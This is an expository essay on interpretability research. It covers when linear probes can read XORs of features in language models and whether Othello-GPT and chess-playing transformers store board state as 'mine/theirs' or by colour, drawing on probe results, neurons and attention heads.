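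The question came up in an exchange between two AI safety researchers, Sam Marks and Rohin Shah. Shah's team had studied contrast-consistent search, a method of looking for a language model's record of what is true without using labels. Researchers write each statement in two versions, one ending in "true" and one in "false", and train a linear probe to give them opposite answers. Before training, they subtract each version's average activations so that the probe can't simply read off the last word.

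Shah's team added the word "banana" to half of the pairs and "shed" to the rest. The method then sometimes sorted the pairs by which word they contained instead of by truth. Marks couldn't see how, since both versions of a pair contain the same extra word, so a probe for "banana" would give the same output for both. Shah replied that the probe was reading the XOR of "banana or shed" and "true or false", which takes opposite values in the two versions. A linear probe can do this only if the XOR has its own direction in the activations.

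Shah also suggested why a model might have one. Write two yes/no facts, a and b, as +1 or −1. Any function of the two has the form

k₀ + k₁·a + k₂·b + k₃·ab

because four coefficients are enough to fit four cases. A model with directions for a, b and their XOR, ab, therefore makes every yes/no function of a and b available to later layers by simple addition.

Shah claimed this only for the case his team had studied, and guessed that XORs were common elsewhere. In January 2024, Marks tried to refute the stronger claim that whenever a model makes two features linearly readable, it also makes their XOR linearly readable.

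### Two reasons to expect the XORs to be missing

Marks's first reason was that probes often work on data unlike their training data. Suppose the activations carry a with strength α along one direction, and ab with strength β along another at right angles to it. A researcher trains a probe for a using only examples with b = +1. In those examples a and ab are equal, so the probe uses both directions, in proportion to their strengths. Its score is

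s = α²·a + β²·ab

When b = +1, the score is (α² + β²)·a, which always has the right sign. When b = −1, it is (α² − β²)·a. If the two strengths are equal, this is zero and the probe does no better than chance. Any feature that stays constant in training and changes in testing could act as b, so probes should fail all the time. In practice, they usually lose some accuracy but keep working.

The second reason was the number of XORs. N features have 2ᴺ − 1 XORs, counting the features themselves and XORs of three or more. For 20 features, that is over a million. A theorem by Forster implies that reading all of them linearly without error takes at least 2^(N/2) dimensions if every combination of the features can occur. LLaMA-2-13B, the model Marks tested, has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features. If a model this size tracks many more features than that, the claim can't hold for XORs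 of every size, but it could still hold for XORs of pairs.

### What Marks found

Marks used statements about the locations of cities and their negations, about 1,500 of each, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gives three basic features: the name, whether the statement contains "not", and whether it is true. Four of the statements show how the XORs work:

| Statement | Alice | "not" | True | Alice XOR "not" | "not" XOR true |
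|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy. | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The last column records whether the city is in the country named, and computing this would help a model judge such statements. The XOR of Alice and "not" has no obvious meaning, so it is the more interesting test.

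Marks trained linear probes on the activations after layer 14 at the full stop that ends each statement, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. The activations have more dimensions than there were training examples (roughly 2,400), so only the test scores are informative. These were perfect or nearly perfect for every XOR Marks tried, including the meaningless one, which confirmed Shah's claim. The result also held when the name came at the end, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and "banana" or "shed".

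Two controls by Marks narrow down why the XOR can be read. In the first, Marks subtracted from each statement's activations the average for its group, negated or unnegated. A linear probe could no longer tell which statements contained "not", but it could still read the XOR of "not" with Alice. The second control showed that training had made the XOR readable. Marks shuffled the weights within each part of the model, which erases what it has learned but keeps the overall spread of the weights. Linear probes could still read the name and the "not", but they scored no better than 75% on the XOR of the two, which a rule can reach by getting three of the four cases right.

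The XOR directions were also weaker than the basic ones. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations vary along them, "not" appeared in the first and the name in the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. By the formula above, a probe for a should therefore still work when b changes. If a is twice as strong as ab, the score falls from 5 to 3 in the same units but keeps its sign. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements did work on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" did much less well on statements with it.

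Other attempts were less successful. One researcher tried the XOR of the name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model and reached at most 75%, although probes for the two basic features scored above 90%. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, other researchers beat 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed two models with 1.4 billion parameters for parity, the XOR of a whole sequence of yes/no values, with best scores of 55% and 56%, barely above chance. Readable XORs are therefore common enough to worry about, but they aren't always present.

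### Preparation or by-product

Marks's result doesn't explain why the XORs are there. They may be useful. Early layers have no information about which combination of facts a later layer will need, so training might favour computing many combinations in advance. Shah pointed out that XORs of three or more features would rarely be useful, which would explain how a model avoids computing exponentially many XORs.

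The XORs could also be a by-product of interference. Suppose the model writes a along a slightly different direction depending on b, u + δ when b = +1 and u − δ when b = −1. The activations then contain

a·(u + b·δ) = a·u + ab·δ

so δ is a direction for the XOR, although nothing in the model was built to compute it. This could happen if one attention head carries both features, because attention paid to one leaves less for the other.

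Marks gave most weight to a third explanation. With 0 and 1 as the two values,

a XOR b = a + b − 2·(a AND b)

so a linear probe can read the XOR wherever it can read the AND. ANDs are often useful: a first name of Michael and a last name of Jordan together identify a person. Even if the model has no use for a particular AND, it may have many other features that correlate with it, and a probe can add up their signals.

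| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for later layers | Deleting the XOR directions makes the model worse at picking up new tasks | no test in the exchange |
| Random nonlinear layers | XORs are readable in a shuffled model | they weren't in LLaMA-2-13B |
| Interference between features | XOR directions are weak, and appear even in small models | weak in LLaMA-2-13B, hardly present in Pythia-70m |
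| Many correlated features | XOR directions are weak, and absent from a shuffled model | both true of LLaMA-2-13B |

The evidence doesn't fully rule out random layers as the source of the XORs. Another researcher passed artificial inputs through ten untrained layers and found readable XORs only when the input repeated each feature many times. Shuffling rules out chance alone, but a trained model could still get XORs by accidentally mixing features that it holds in many copies. The last two explanations are hard to tell apart, and more than one may be true.

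### Weight size as a measure

The toy network in *Compressed Computation* shows how an XOR can be readable without being a goal of training. It receives 100 yes/no inputs, three of them on at a time, and learns to compute the AND of every pair. After training, each hidden unit gives every input one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs there are therefore four kinds of unit. If we ignore the other inputs and add a constant of 0.05, their activations are:

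| First input | Second input | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| on | off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| on | on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No column is a weighted sum of the others, so a linear readout can produce any pattern of four answers. Although the network was trained only to compute the AND, a linear readout can compute the XOR by multiplying the second and third kinds of unit by 20/3, the fourth by −40/3, and the first by 0.

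The XOR needs larger weights than a single input does, which can explain why probes still work on new data. With one unit of each kind, the smallest weights that detect the first input using only cases where the second is off are 4, 4, −2 and −2, with 0.2 subtracted from the total. In those cases, the score is 1 when the first input is on and 0 when it is off. When the second input is on, the scores become 0.8 and 0.1. A cutoff of 0.5 still gets every case right, even though the XOR can be read perfectly from the same units.

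A probe's weight size therefore gives some indication of how prominent a feature is, but this depends on the training method. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares can sometimes reverse the preference. Weight size also can't show whether the network uses the feature, because a later layer can have large weights too.

### Probe degree as a measure

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a different measure, the lowest polynomial degree a probe needs. A linear probe has degree 1, and a probe that can multiply two activations has degree 2. They report that XOR needs degree 2 at every layer they tested in two Pythia models, which seems to contradict Marks.

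Their task design removes the conflict. They gave the models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true.", trained a linear probe for each of the three facts, and fitted the polynomials to the three probes' scores rather than to the full activations. Even if the activations had a separate direction for A XOR B, the polynomials would not have received it as an input. XOR needs degree 2 in this experiment because the only inputs are the scores for A, B and C. Marks's probes, by contrast, had access to all 5,120 dimensions of the activations.

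Lee and Kondor's artificial test has the same limitation. They placed two yes/no values in a 64-dimensional space by a random linear map plus a constant. A linear probe got their XOR right 50.1% of the time, and a degree-2 probe was always right. But this space contains directions only for the two values. If it also had a direction for their XOR, a linear probe would have been enough.

They also tested probes for whether a subject and a verb agree in number, and the best degree-2 probe clearly beat a linear one. The subject and verb came from different sentences, so the model could not have computed their agreement.

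The degree depends on which ingredients the network stores, so Lee and Kondor's conclusion that it belongs to the task and not to the network or layer holds only once those ingredients are fixed. If a network stores r and p, colour has degree 2 and the relative state has degree 1. If it stores c and p, the degrees are swapped. The degree is useful for Othello because of this dependence. Lee and Kondor also prove that reversible linear changes to the activations, with or without an added constant, leave the degree the same, so it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

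Their simplest degree-2 probe would suit the conjecture about the original nonlinear probe well. It multiplies two linear scores:

s = (u·x + k₁) · (v·x + k₂)

If Othello-GPT stores r and p, this probe should recover colour almost perfectly. Its vector u should extract the disc's relative state, and v the side to move. The same v should work for all 64 squares. A probe with a hidden layer can learn many other functions, so its success is less specific evidence that the network stores r and p.

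### Storing a feature and reading it

Researchers often say that a network "represents" a feature linearly without separating two claims. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state them as two equations. The first concerns storing. The activations x are a sum in which each feature's value zᵢ multiplies a fixed vector aᵢ:

x = z₁·a₁ + z₂·a₂ + … + zₘ·aₘ

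The second concerns reading. For each feature there is a probe vector bᵢ that recovers its value, at least approximately:

bᵢ · x ≈ zᵢ

The vector that reads a feature can differ from the vector that stores it. Suppose a two-dimensional network stores r along (1, 0) and p along (1, 1), so that x = (r + p, p). The vector that reads r is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves r. A vector that reads a feature well must be at right angles to the vectors that store the other features, but the storing vectors needn't be at right angles to one another. So a probe's weights may not point in the direction in which the network stores the feature.

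A network can also store features linearly in a way that no linear probe can read. When only k of m features are active at once, about k·log(m/k) neurons are enough for a decoder that can use any method. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs nearly k²·log(m/k). With too few neurons, the other active features interfere with every linear reading.

Even if Othello-GPT stores colour linearly, crowding seems an unlikely reason for the linear probes to fail. The network has 512 dimensions. Separate directions for whether each square is occupied, its relative state and its colour would take up 192, and the side to move would take up one more. If these directions were independent of one another and of whatever else the network stores, a linear probe could read colour exactly. For crowding to cause the failure, a large number of other features would have to interfere with colour while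 leaving the relative state almost untouched.

Marks found the opposite case, where a probe can read an XOR that the network may never have stored as a separate feature. We can't use the storing equation to decide whether it did, either. A network that stores a, b and their AND fits the equation, but the XOR is a weighted sum of those three, so we can rewrite the same activations as a sum of a, b and the XOR. Both descriptions are correct, and we can only choose between them by looking at the later layers.

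### Which probes should succeed on Othello-GPT

With these possibilities in view, we can extend the earlier comparison of two imaginary networks to a third, which stores colour, side and relative state. The last column concerns a colour probe trained on Black's turns and tested on White's:

| The activations carry | Relative probe | Colour probe | Side-to-move probe | Black's probe on White's turns |
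|---|---|---|---|---|
| relative state and side | succeeds | fails | succeeds | right if we swap black and white |
| colour and side | fails | succeeds | succeeds | right without the swap |
| all three, equally strong | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | guesses |
| Measured in Othello-GPT or a close copy | 99.6% | 74.5% to 79.6% | over 99% | mostly right with the swap |

In the third network, the relative state might be a by-product like the XOR of Alice and "not". The relative probe succeeds there too, so the low score on colour matters as much to the argument as the high score on the relative target.

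The transfer test supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. On Black's turns colour and relative state are equal, so in the third network a probe would use both directions, and on White's turns they would cancel. But the probe would still work with the swap if the relative direction were much stronger than the colour direction. Nanda's result therefore shows that the relative direction dominates, but doesn't rule out a colour direction.

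The table omits the case of a network that stores colour and relative state but not the side to move. The side-to-move probe tests for this case, because the side would then be the XOR of the two stored variables and a linear probe could not read it. Baldwin's result is evidence against this case, though it comes from a separately trained network.

A linear probe could still miss a very weak colour direction, since reading it would take large weights and perhaps longer training. If networks often produce XORs by accident, it is somewhat surprising that Othello-GPT shows so little sign of one for colour. The number of active features may partly explain this. In the toy network, the variance of a readout's error grows with the square of the number of active inputs. The toy has three active inputs, while an Othello board has 34 discs on average, so with equally many hidden units the variance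 would be about 130 times as large. The networks are very different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that accidental XORs should be much noisier in Othello-GPT.

Linear probes failed on colour at every depth, while the relative state was already mostly readable after the first layer. This also counts against the relative state being a by-product. In each of the accidental explanations, the XOR comes from two features that are themselves linearly readable, and in LLaMA-2-13B those features were stronger than their XOR. If "mine or theirs" were an accidental XOR of colour and side, a linear probe should find colour at least as easily as the relative state. Othello-GPT must therefore compute the relative state without first representing colour linearly.

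## Whether the task itself favours mine and theirs

The rules of Othello make it somewhat useful for a network to compute the relative state directly. Nanda points out that Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour, and that the network has to play both sides. Hazineh and colleagues argue that working out the legal moves only requires knowing which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. If they are right, researchers' choice of the relative target is less arbitrary. But only the weaker form of this argument holds up.

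### Legal moves and the next board

As before, r is +1 for mine and −1 for theirs, and now also 0 for empty. A move to an empty square is legal if, in at least one direction, the next one or more squares all have r = −1 and the square after them has r = +1. This rule uses neither colour nor the side to move. In terms of colour, the move needs one or more discs with c = −p, followed by a disc with c = p, so the rule must include p.

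The position after C5 and C6 shows how much depends on p. Black has discs on C5, D4 and E5, and White has discs on C6, D5 and E4. With these six discs on the board, the legal moves are:

| Side to move | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Black | C7, D6, E3, F4 |
| White | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

The two lists have no square in common, although the colours are the same in both rows.

The relative board also contains everything needed to compute the next relative board. The player places a disc, flips the discs it outflanks, and then all the signs swap because the other player is about to move. If s is the square just played and F is the set of flipped discs, the new board is

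r′ = −1 on s and on every disc in F

r′ = −r everywhere else

Suppose Black now plays C7, which flips C6. Black then owns C5, C6, C7, D4 and E5, so these five discs become "theirs" for White, and D5 and E4 become "mine". This calculation doesn't depend on the player being Black. The corresponding rule for colours sets the played square s and the flipped squares F to the player's colour p and leaves the other discs unchanged, so it changes fewer entries but depends on p.

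Passes can also be worked out from the relative board alone. If r′ leaves the next player without a legal move, but −r′ would allow one, that player passes and the new board is −r′. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) gives formal rules for Othello in which a forced pass counts as the player's only legal move, and this move swaps all the signs on the relative board.

The weaker form of the argument is therefore correct. The relative board is enough to determine the legal moves now and later, while the colour board is enough only when combined with the side to move.

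### Whether it is the smallest sufficient state

A stronger claim would be that the relative board is the smallest sufficient record, so that an efficient network would have to arrive at it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to test this. It treats a game as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for any two states of the smallest such machine, some sequence of further moves is legal from one but not the other. Merging all histories that allow the same sequences of further moves therefore gives the smallest sufficient record.

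The task seems at first to favour the relative board. If each position is paired with a twin that has all the colours swapped and the other player to move, both have the same relative board. They therefore have the same continuations, because a move in the training data names a square and not a colour. The relative board merges these two positions, which a record of colours and side keeps separate, so it would seem to halve the number of states.

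But without passes, a game can never reach both a position and its twin. Each move adds one disc, so a board with N discs comes after N − 4 moves, and Black is to move exactly when N is even:

p = (−1)^N

The twin breaks this rule because it has the same number of discs but the opposite player to move. The example position has six discs and Black to move. Its twin would have six discs and White to move, but after two moves it is always Black's turn.

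In games without passes, the relative board distinguishes every position that the colour board does, because the number of discs gives the side to move, p, and p converts either board into the other. The claim that the colour board needs the side to move as well therefore has to be qualified, since the colour board already determines it through the disc count. But a rule that looks at a few neighbouring squares can't work out the side this way, because that requires knowing whether the total number of discs is odd or even.

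A position and its twin can in principle both be reachable if the histories that lead to them differ by an odd number of passes. Passes come mostly near the end of the game, so few such merges are likely.

The relative board records more than is needed to determine future legal moves. Boards on which only one particular square is empty fall into just two classes, depending on whether anybody can still play there. The move list is the same whichever player makes that move, yet the other 63 discs allow 2⁶³ relative labellings (not all of them reachable). More generally, once every line through a disc is full, no future move can flip that disc or use it to flip others, so the smallest sufficient record would drop its label. Nobody appears to have reported separately how accurately linear probes read such discs. If probes can still read them, the network keeps more of the board than future legal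 moves require.

Othello-GPT also needs a compact state less than an automaton does, because at every position it can attend to the whole list of moves so far, while an automaton has only its current state.

Vafa and colleagues turn the theorem into two tests of a model's outputs. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the continuations it allows differ in the right ways after histories that lead to different states. They designed these tests because predicting legal next moves can be too easy. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that ignores the board and always gives the seven columns equal probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

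We could run the compression test on a position and its twin in the rare cases where both are reachable. But the test depends only on outputs, so any network that plays correctly should pass it, whether it stores colours or relative labels. We therefore can't use minimality to determine which board the network stores.

### One rule for both players

The relative board does save something, but the saving is in rules and not in states. Take one way of making C7 a legal move, in which C7 is empty, C6 is theirs and C5 is mine. With e = 1 if C7 is empty and 0 otherwise, a single hidden unit can detect this pattern:

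ReLU(r(C5) − r(C6) + e − 2)

Its output is 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The same unit works on both players' turns.

With colours, the pattern takes two units, one for each player:

Black to move: ReLU(c(C5) − c(C6) + p + e − 3)

White to move: ReLU(c(C6) − c(C5) − p + e − 3)

One unit can't do both jobs, for the same reason that a linear probe can't compute XOR. With C7 empty, c(C5), c(C6) and p all change sign between the two cases in which the unit should respond, and also between the two in which the same discs are paired with the wrong player. No weighted sum of them plus a constant can be positive in both of the first two cases and in neither of the other two.

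There are 960 patterns like this on the board, counting every playable square, direction and possible number of outflanked discs. A network with a separate detector for each would need 960 units with relative labels and 1,920 with colours. Othello-GPT may instead share units between patterns. But using the same detector for both players also helps during training, because examples from odd and even moves adjust the same weights. With colours, each detector would learn from only one player's turns.

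This still doesn't require the network to store the relative board from the start. It could keep track of colours and convert them just before checking for legal moves:

r = ReLU(c + p) + ReLU(−c − p) − 1

This formula also gives 0 for an empty square, so 128 hidden units would convert the whole board, far fewer than the 960 extra detectors. Reuse is therefore a reason to expect the step that finds legal moves to take relative labels as input, but not a reason to expect those labels early in the network. Tracking flips is a reason to expect them earlier, because which discs a past move flipped also depended on which discs belonged to the player who moved, not on whether that player was Black. Finding out whether units and attention heads actually reuse a rule in this way would require examining them directly.

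One objection is that Othello has other symmetries that the network seems to ignore. Rotating the board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. A network could therefore get by with even fewer rules if it rotated boards into a standard orientation. Othello-GPT doesn't appear to do this, since a probe with fixed weights for D4 recovers the state of that square in nearly every game. So a symmetry in the rules doesn't by itself show that a network will use it.

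A network that rotates the board has to rotate its predictions back at the end, but one that swaps the colours and the player to move does not, because the legal squares stay the same. This depends on how researchers write the moves down. If the vocabulary had 120 words, with separate words for "Black plays C7" and "White plays C7", the network would have to bring the colour back in before choosing a word, and the relative board would lose part of its advantage. Training a network on such a vocabulary would test how much the task contributes to the result.

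### After a pass

After an odd number of passes, relative labels based on the actual player to move are the opposite of those based on move parity. The network could store either version.

The answer matters for what the network has learned, because labels that follow the real player use a concept from the game, while labels that follow move parity depend on whether a move's position in the list is odd or even. With parity, the network would need a further step to find the right moves after a pass.

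Sources seem to disagree about whether the input marks passes because they describe different networks. The network Baldwin trained has a token for passing. The network released by Li and colleagues has a 60-word vocabulary without one, so it has to infer passes from the moves alone.

Garg reports that 99.94% of the model's moves are legal overall and 98.67% are legal after a pass. The error rate after a pass is more than 20 times the overall rate, but it is still only 1.33%.

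A network that relied on move parity alone would do much worse. Right after a pass, parity indicates the player who has just passed, and that player has no legal moves. The network might handle this by choosing the other player's moves whenever it finds none for the first. But this would fail one move later, because parity would still indicate the wrong player, who would now usually have legal moves, and the network would pick one of those.

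Cao and colleagues class this kind of mistake, a move that would have been legal on the other player's turn, separately from moves to occupied squares and moves that outflank nothing. Averaged over 1,000 games, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on but stays below about 7%. This figure is higher than Garg's error rate because it includes all the probability on illegal squares, while Garg counts only first choices. An average over all games can't show what happens in the few that contain a pass.

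These results show that the network's output usually follows the real player, but not which version of the relative board the network stores, because it could store the parity version and correct for passes later.

Probes could settle this, but no published study appears to report a probe's accuracy on positions after a pass. Nanda's first experiments left out games with passes. Hazineh and colleagues describe the network as switching sides according to input length, which is the parity version, while Cao and colleagues and Baldwin used the real player. All of them found that linear probes work well, as one would expect if few positions come after an odd number of passes.

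Baldwin's probe for the side to move doesn't help much either. Baldwin argues that sequence length doesn't always determine who moves next, because a pass lets one player place two discs in a row. But if each pass has its own token, the players' tokens alternate strictly and the length does determine who moves next. The probe's accuracy of over 99% might then come from reading the parity of the length. If the game sequences leave out pass tokens, the argument holds, but overall accuracy is still weak evidence about the rare positions after a pass.

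The hypotheses make clearly different predictions for games with exactly one pass. The table gives the expected results on occupied squares for a probe trained on ordinary positions:

| What the network stores | Scored by the real player | Scored by move parity |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that follow the real player | nearly all right | nearly all wrong |
| Labels that follow move parity | nearly all wrong | nearly all right |
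| Parity labels first, corrected in later layers | right only in later layers | right only in earlier layers |

The third possibility is plausible right after a pass. Since the input doesn't mark the pass, the network has to compute most of the board, detect that one player has no legal move, and then update whose turn it is, all within eight layers. A few moves later the task is easier, because attention can bring in results from earlier positions. This could also explain why the network makes more mistakes after a pass. The experiment could use the existing network and probes on a set of games with one pass.

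### Chess

Chess is a harder test of the argument from symmetry because pawns move in opposite directions. A pawn on e4 captures on d5 or f5 if it is white, and on d3 or f3 if it is black. Knowing that "my pawn" is on e4 is therefore not enough to find its legal moves. Swapping the colours preserves the rules only if one also reflects the board from top to bottom, so that e2 becomes e7. A half-turn wouldn't work, because it would move the kings' starting squares from the e-file to the d-file.

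This gives a chess network three natural ways to record the pieces:

- by colour, as white and black
- as mine and theirs, on the usual squares
- as mine and theirs, on a board reflected on Black's turns

In chess, labelling pieces as mine or theirs lets a network reuse its rules for rooks, bishops, knights and queens, but it needs separate rules for each player's pawns, which are half of the pieces at the start. To reuse all its rules, the network also has to reflect the squares in the input and then reflect its chosen move back. In Othello, the mine/theirs labels let a network reuse every rule without reflecting anything, which is why the relative board is convenient there.

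DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, receives the board from the point of view of the player about to move, with that player's pieces and the opponent's in separate parts of the input. It also receives that player's colour. This shows that people who build such systems find the relative form useful, but it doesn't show that a network would discover it. Li and colleagues contrast AlphaZero with their own approach, which was to build in as little as possible.

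Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied networks that had to find their own form. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks predict one character at a time and never receive a board. Linear probes then sorted each square into 13 classes, six kinds of piece for each player plus empty. The best probes scored as follows on 10,000 new games:

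| Network | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |

Karvonen describes the target as "mine" and "yours", following the Othello result, but trained one set of 64 probes on White's turns and another on Black's. "My pawn" always means "white pawn" in the first set and "black pawn" in the second, so within each set the relative target is the same as the colour target. The 99.6% shows that linear probes can read the pieces when the side to move is fixed, which would be possible under all three ways of recording them.

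An earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024), gives a better clue. Besides separate probes, Karvonen trained a single linear probe for white and black pieces on all turns together. The single probe reached 86%, while the separate probes reached between 98.0% and 99.2%, depending on the network. Karvonen concluded that the network uses "my" and "their" pieces, and guessed that it learns one "program" for choosing moves and reuses it for both players.

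The drop to 86% is evidence against the network storing colour in the same way on every turn, since one probe would then have been enough. It gives less support to the rest of the conclusion, because a single colour probe should also fail if the network reflects the board or uses unrelated directions on the two players' turns. The text format makes the last possibility realistic, because the probes read the activations at a full stop before White's moves and at a space before Black's. The score is also hard to compare with the 75% in Othello, because a chess probe can score well without reading colour from the network. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, and for much of the game a piece's location is a good clue to its colour. Nobody has measured how well a probe could score on this target from those regularities alone.

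Karvonen also tested whether the network uses what the probes found. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, without changing the text of the game. Karvonen then checked whether the network's next moves were legal on a board without the piece. For the 16-layer network, 92.0% of them were, compared with 40.5% without the edit. So these directions affect the network's moves. But each direction came from probes for one player's turns, when "mine" always means the same colour, so the edit should work under any of the three schemes.

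The test that Nanda used in Othello would separate them. A researcher would take the probes for White's turns and apply them to Black's turns without retraining:

| How the network records pieces | What makes White's probes work on Black's turns |
|---|---|
| By colour | nothing needs to change |
| Mine and theirs, usual squares | swap white and black in the answers |
| Mine and theirs, reflected board | swap white and black, and reflect the squares |
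| Unrelated directions for each player | neither change helps |

The network might also mix these schemes, for instance by reusing its directions for rooks and knights but not for pawns, so the researcher should score each kind of piece separately. Karvonen has published the networks, the games and the code for training the probes, but doesn't report this test.

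## Evidence from inside the network that does not rest on the probe's labels

A linear probe's accuracy can't show whether Othello-GPT's later layers take the relative state as input, so researchers have to examine the neurons and attention heads. A neuron is one of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer's MLP. Much like a linear probe, it responds to a weighted sum of the activations, with the same weights at every move. But its weights come from training the network, and no researcher chose a target for it.

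### The neuron that came before the probe

Nanda considered taking apart one of the original nonlinear probes, decided it would be laborious, and looked at the network instead. He did not start from a hypothesis about labels. His main tool was activation patching, in which a researcher runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, copies one part's activations from the first run into the second, and checks how much of the first run's output this restores.

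Nanda's two inputs were 30-move games that differed only in the last move, which was H0 in one and G0 in the other. (He numbers the columns from 0, so his H0 is H1 in the notation of Li and colleagues.) C0 was a legal next move after H0 but not after G0. When he copied whole layers, the MLPs in layers 0, 5 and 6 had the largest effects. Copying only neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored 75% of the lost score for C0.

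Patching alone couldn't distinguish colour from relative state, because the same player was to move in both runs. Nanda found a clue by running the network on 50 other games, about 3,000 moves, and looking at the 30 moves on which the neuron was most active. The boards at those moves showed the alternating pattern described earlier, with white on D1 and black on E2 in some and the reverse in others.

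Averaging the colours over these boards would hide the pattern, because the two cases cancel. Nanda multiplied the colours by +1 and −1 on alternate moves and averaged again, and the result clearly showed an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2. With C0 empty, these discs make C0 a legal move, and the neuron raises the score for C0. A few other neurons also showed a clear pattern only after the multiplication.

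Nanda then wrote in his notes that linear probes might fail because the game is turn-based, and he immediately trained probes on odd and even moves. So he had the relative hypothesis before he trained any probe. He already knew that linear probes had failed on colour, but he got the idea of what to try instead from the neuron. He first thought in terms of the "next" and "previous" player, and Chris Olah later suggested the simpler "mine" and "theirs".

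The neuron is also evidence about the input to the later layers. It responds to two opposite colour patterns, depending on the side to move, and no weighted sum of the colours and the side to move can produce that response. Some earlier part of the network must have already combined the colours with the side to move, or computed the relative state directly.

This reasoning uses only colours and move numbers, and it could have supported a description in terms of colour instead. A neuron that responded to white on D1 and black on E2 only when Black was to move would have shown a clear pattern in the ordinary average. However, the sample was small, and the 30 strongest responses don't show everything a neuron responds to. Nanda also didn't count how many neurons fit each description.

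### What Olah predicted

Nanda's result favours Olah's earlier prediction, that the original probe was working from a linear representation, over Wattenberg's. As Nanda reports it, however, Olah didn't specify which features the network stores linearly. A prediction that some linear target exists is almost empty, because a researcher can construct one for any network. Olah's prediction was more specific, since it implied features simple enough for a small probe to turn into colours, but it would have been equally right if the features had been something other than mine and theirs. Its success therefore supports looking for linear features in general, and gives little support to the relative target in particular. The neuron is stronger evidence for the relative target, because it pointed to that target and the probe could then have failed on it.

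### Attention heads that switch sides

Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend to only one side's moves. In the first layer, heads 4 and 7 attend only to the current player's moves, and heads 1, 3 and 8 attend only to the opponent's. Researchers can see this in the attention weights without a probe or board labels.

The pattern distinguishes the two ways of describing moves. A head that followed Black would attend to odd-numbered moves throughout the game. A head that follows the opponent has to switch after every move:

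| Latest move | Attended by a head that follows Black | Attended by a head that follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (White's) | 9, 7, 5, … | 10, 8, 6, … |
| 11 (Black's) | 11, 9, 7, … | 11, 9, 7, … |
| 12 (White's) | 11, 9, 7, … | 12, 10, 8, … |

The heads that Nanda and colleagues describe switch.

Attention can do this easily because it involves a multiplication. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the score that decides how much move t attends to move s as

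score(t, s) = xₜ · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · xₛᵀ

where xₜ and xₛ are the activations at the two moves and W_Q and W_K are fixed matrices. Write π for the parity of a move, +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd. If the activations carry π, the matrices can produce a score proportional to πₜ · πₛ, which is high when both moves are odd or both are even. This is the same kind of product that a linear probe for colour can't compute.

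The head can then copy a fixed vector from each move it attends to. If one head follows the opponent's moves and copies a vector meaning "this square is theirs", and another head does the same for "mine", the network has the relative board except for the flips, without having to represent any disc as black or white. This may be why the relative state is already mostly readable after the first layer.

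The attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not how the head uses that information. A network that stored colours might also use such heads, for example to compute which discs the latest move could have helped to flip. The pattern also doesn't show whether the heads follow the player or only the parity of the move, because the two agree in games without passes.

### Circuits for flips and legal moves

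Later researchers looked for the circuits that turn this draft into a finished board. Cao and colleagues describe one that Jennifer Lin and others found in 2024. After a move outflanks some discs, a neuron in the layer 1 MLP fires and flips them in the network's record of the board.

Lin's group worked out one such rule in detail. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule of thumb is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the board. The group's best guess was that the network computes the board state with a "bag of heuristics" like this one, though they couldn't rule out that it also learned a more compact method.

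The rule doesn't depend on who played A4, and the token for A4 is the same for both players. Whoever played it is now the opponent of the player about to move, so the flipped discs are "theirs" on either turn. One neuron can therefore write the change with one fixed vector, whereas if the board were represented in colours, it would have to write opposite changes for the two players.

One researcher found related evidence in a smaller network that plays on a six-by-six board. Linear probes could read the previous board, from the current player's point of view, almost as well as the current one, and could also read which discs the latest move had captured. This fits a rule that changes captured discs to "theirs" and leaves the others unchanged. But this network, like Othello-GPT, has too few layers to build the whole board by applying such a rule once per layer.

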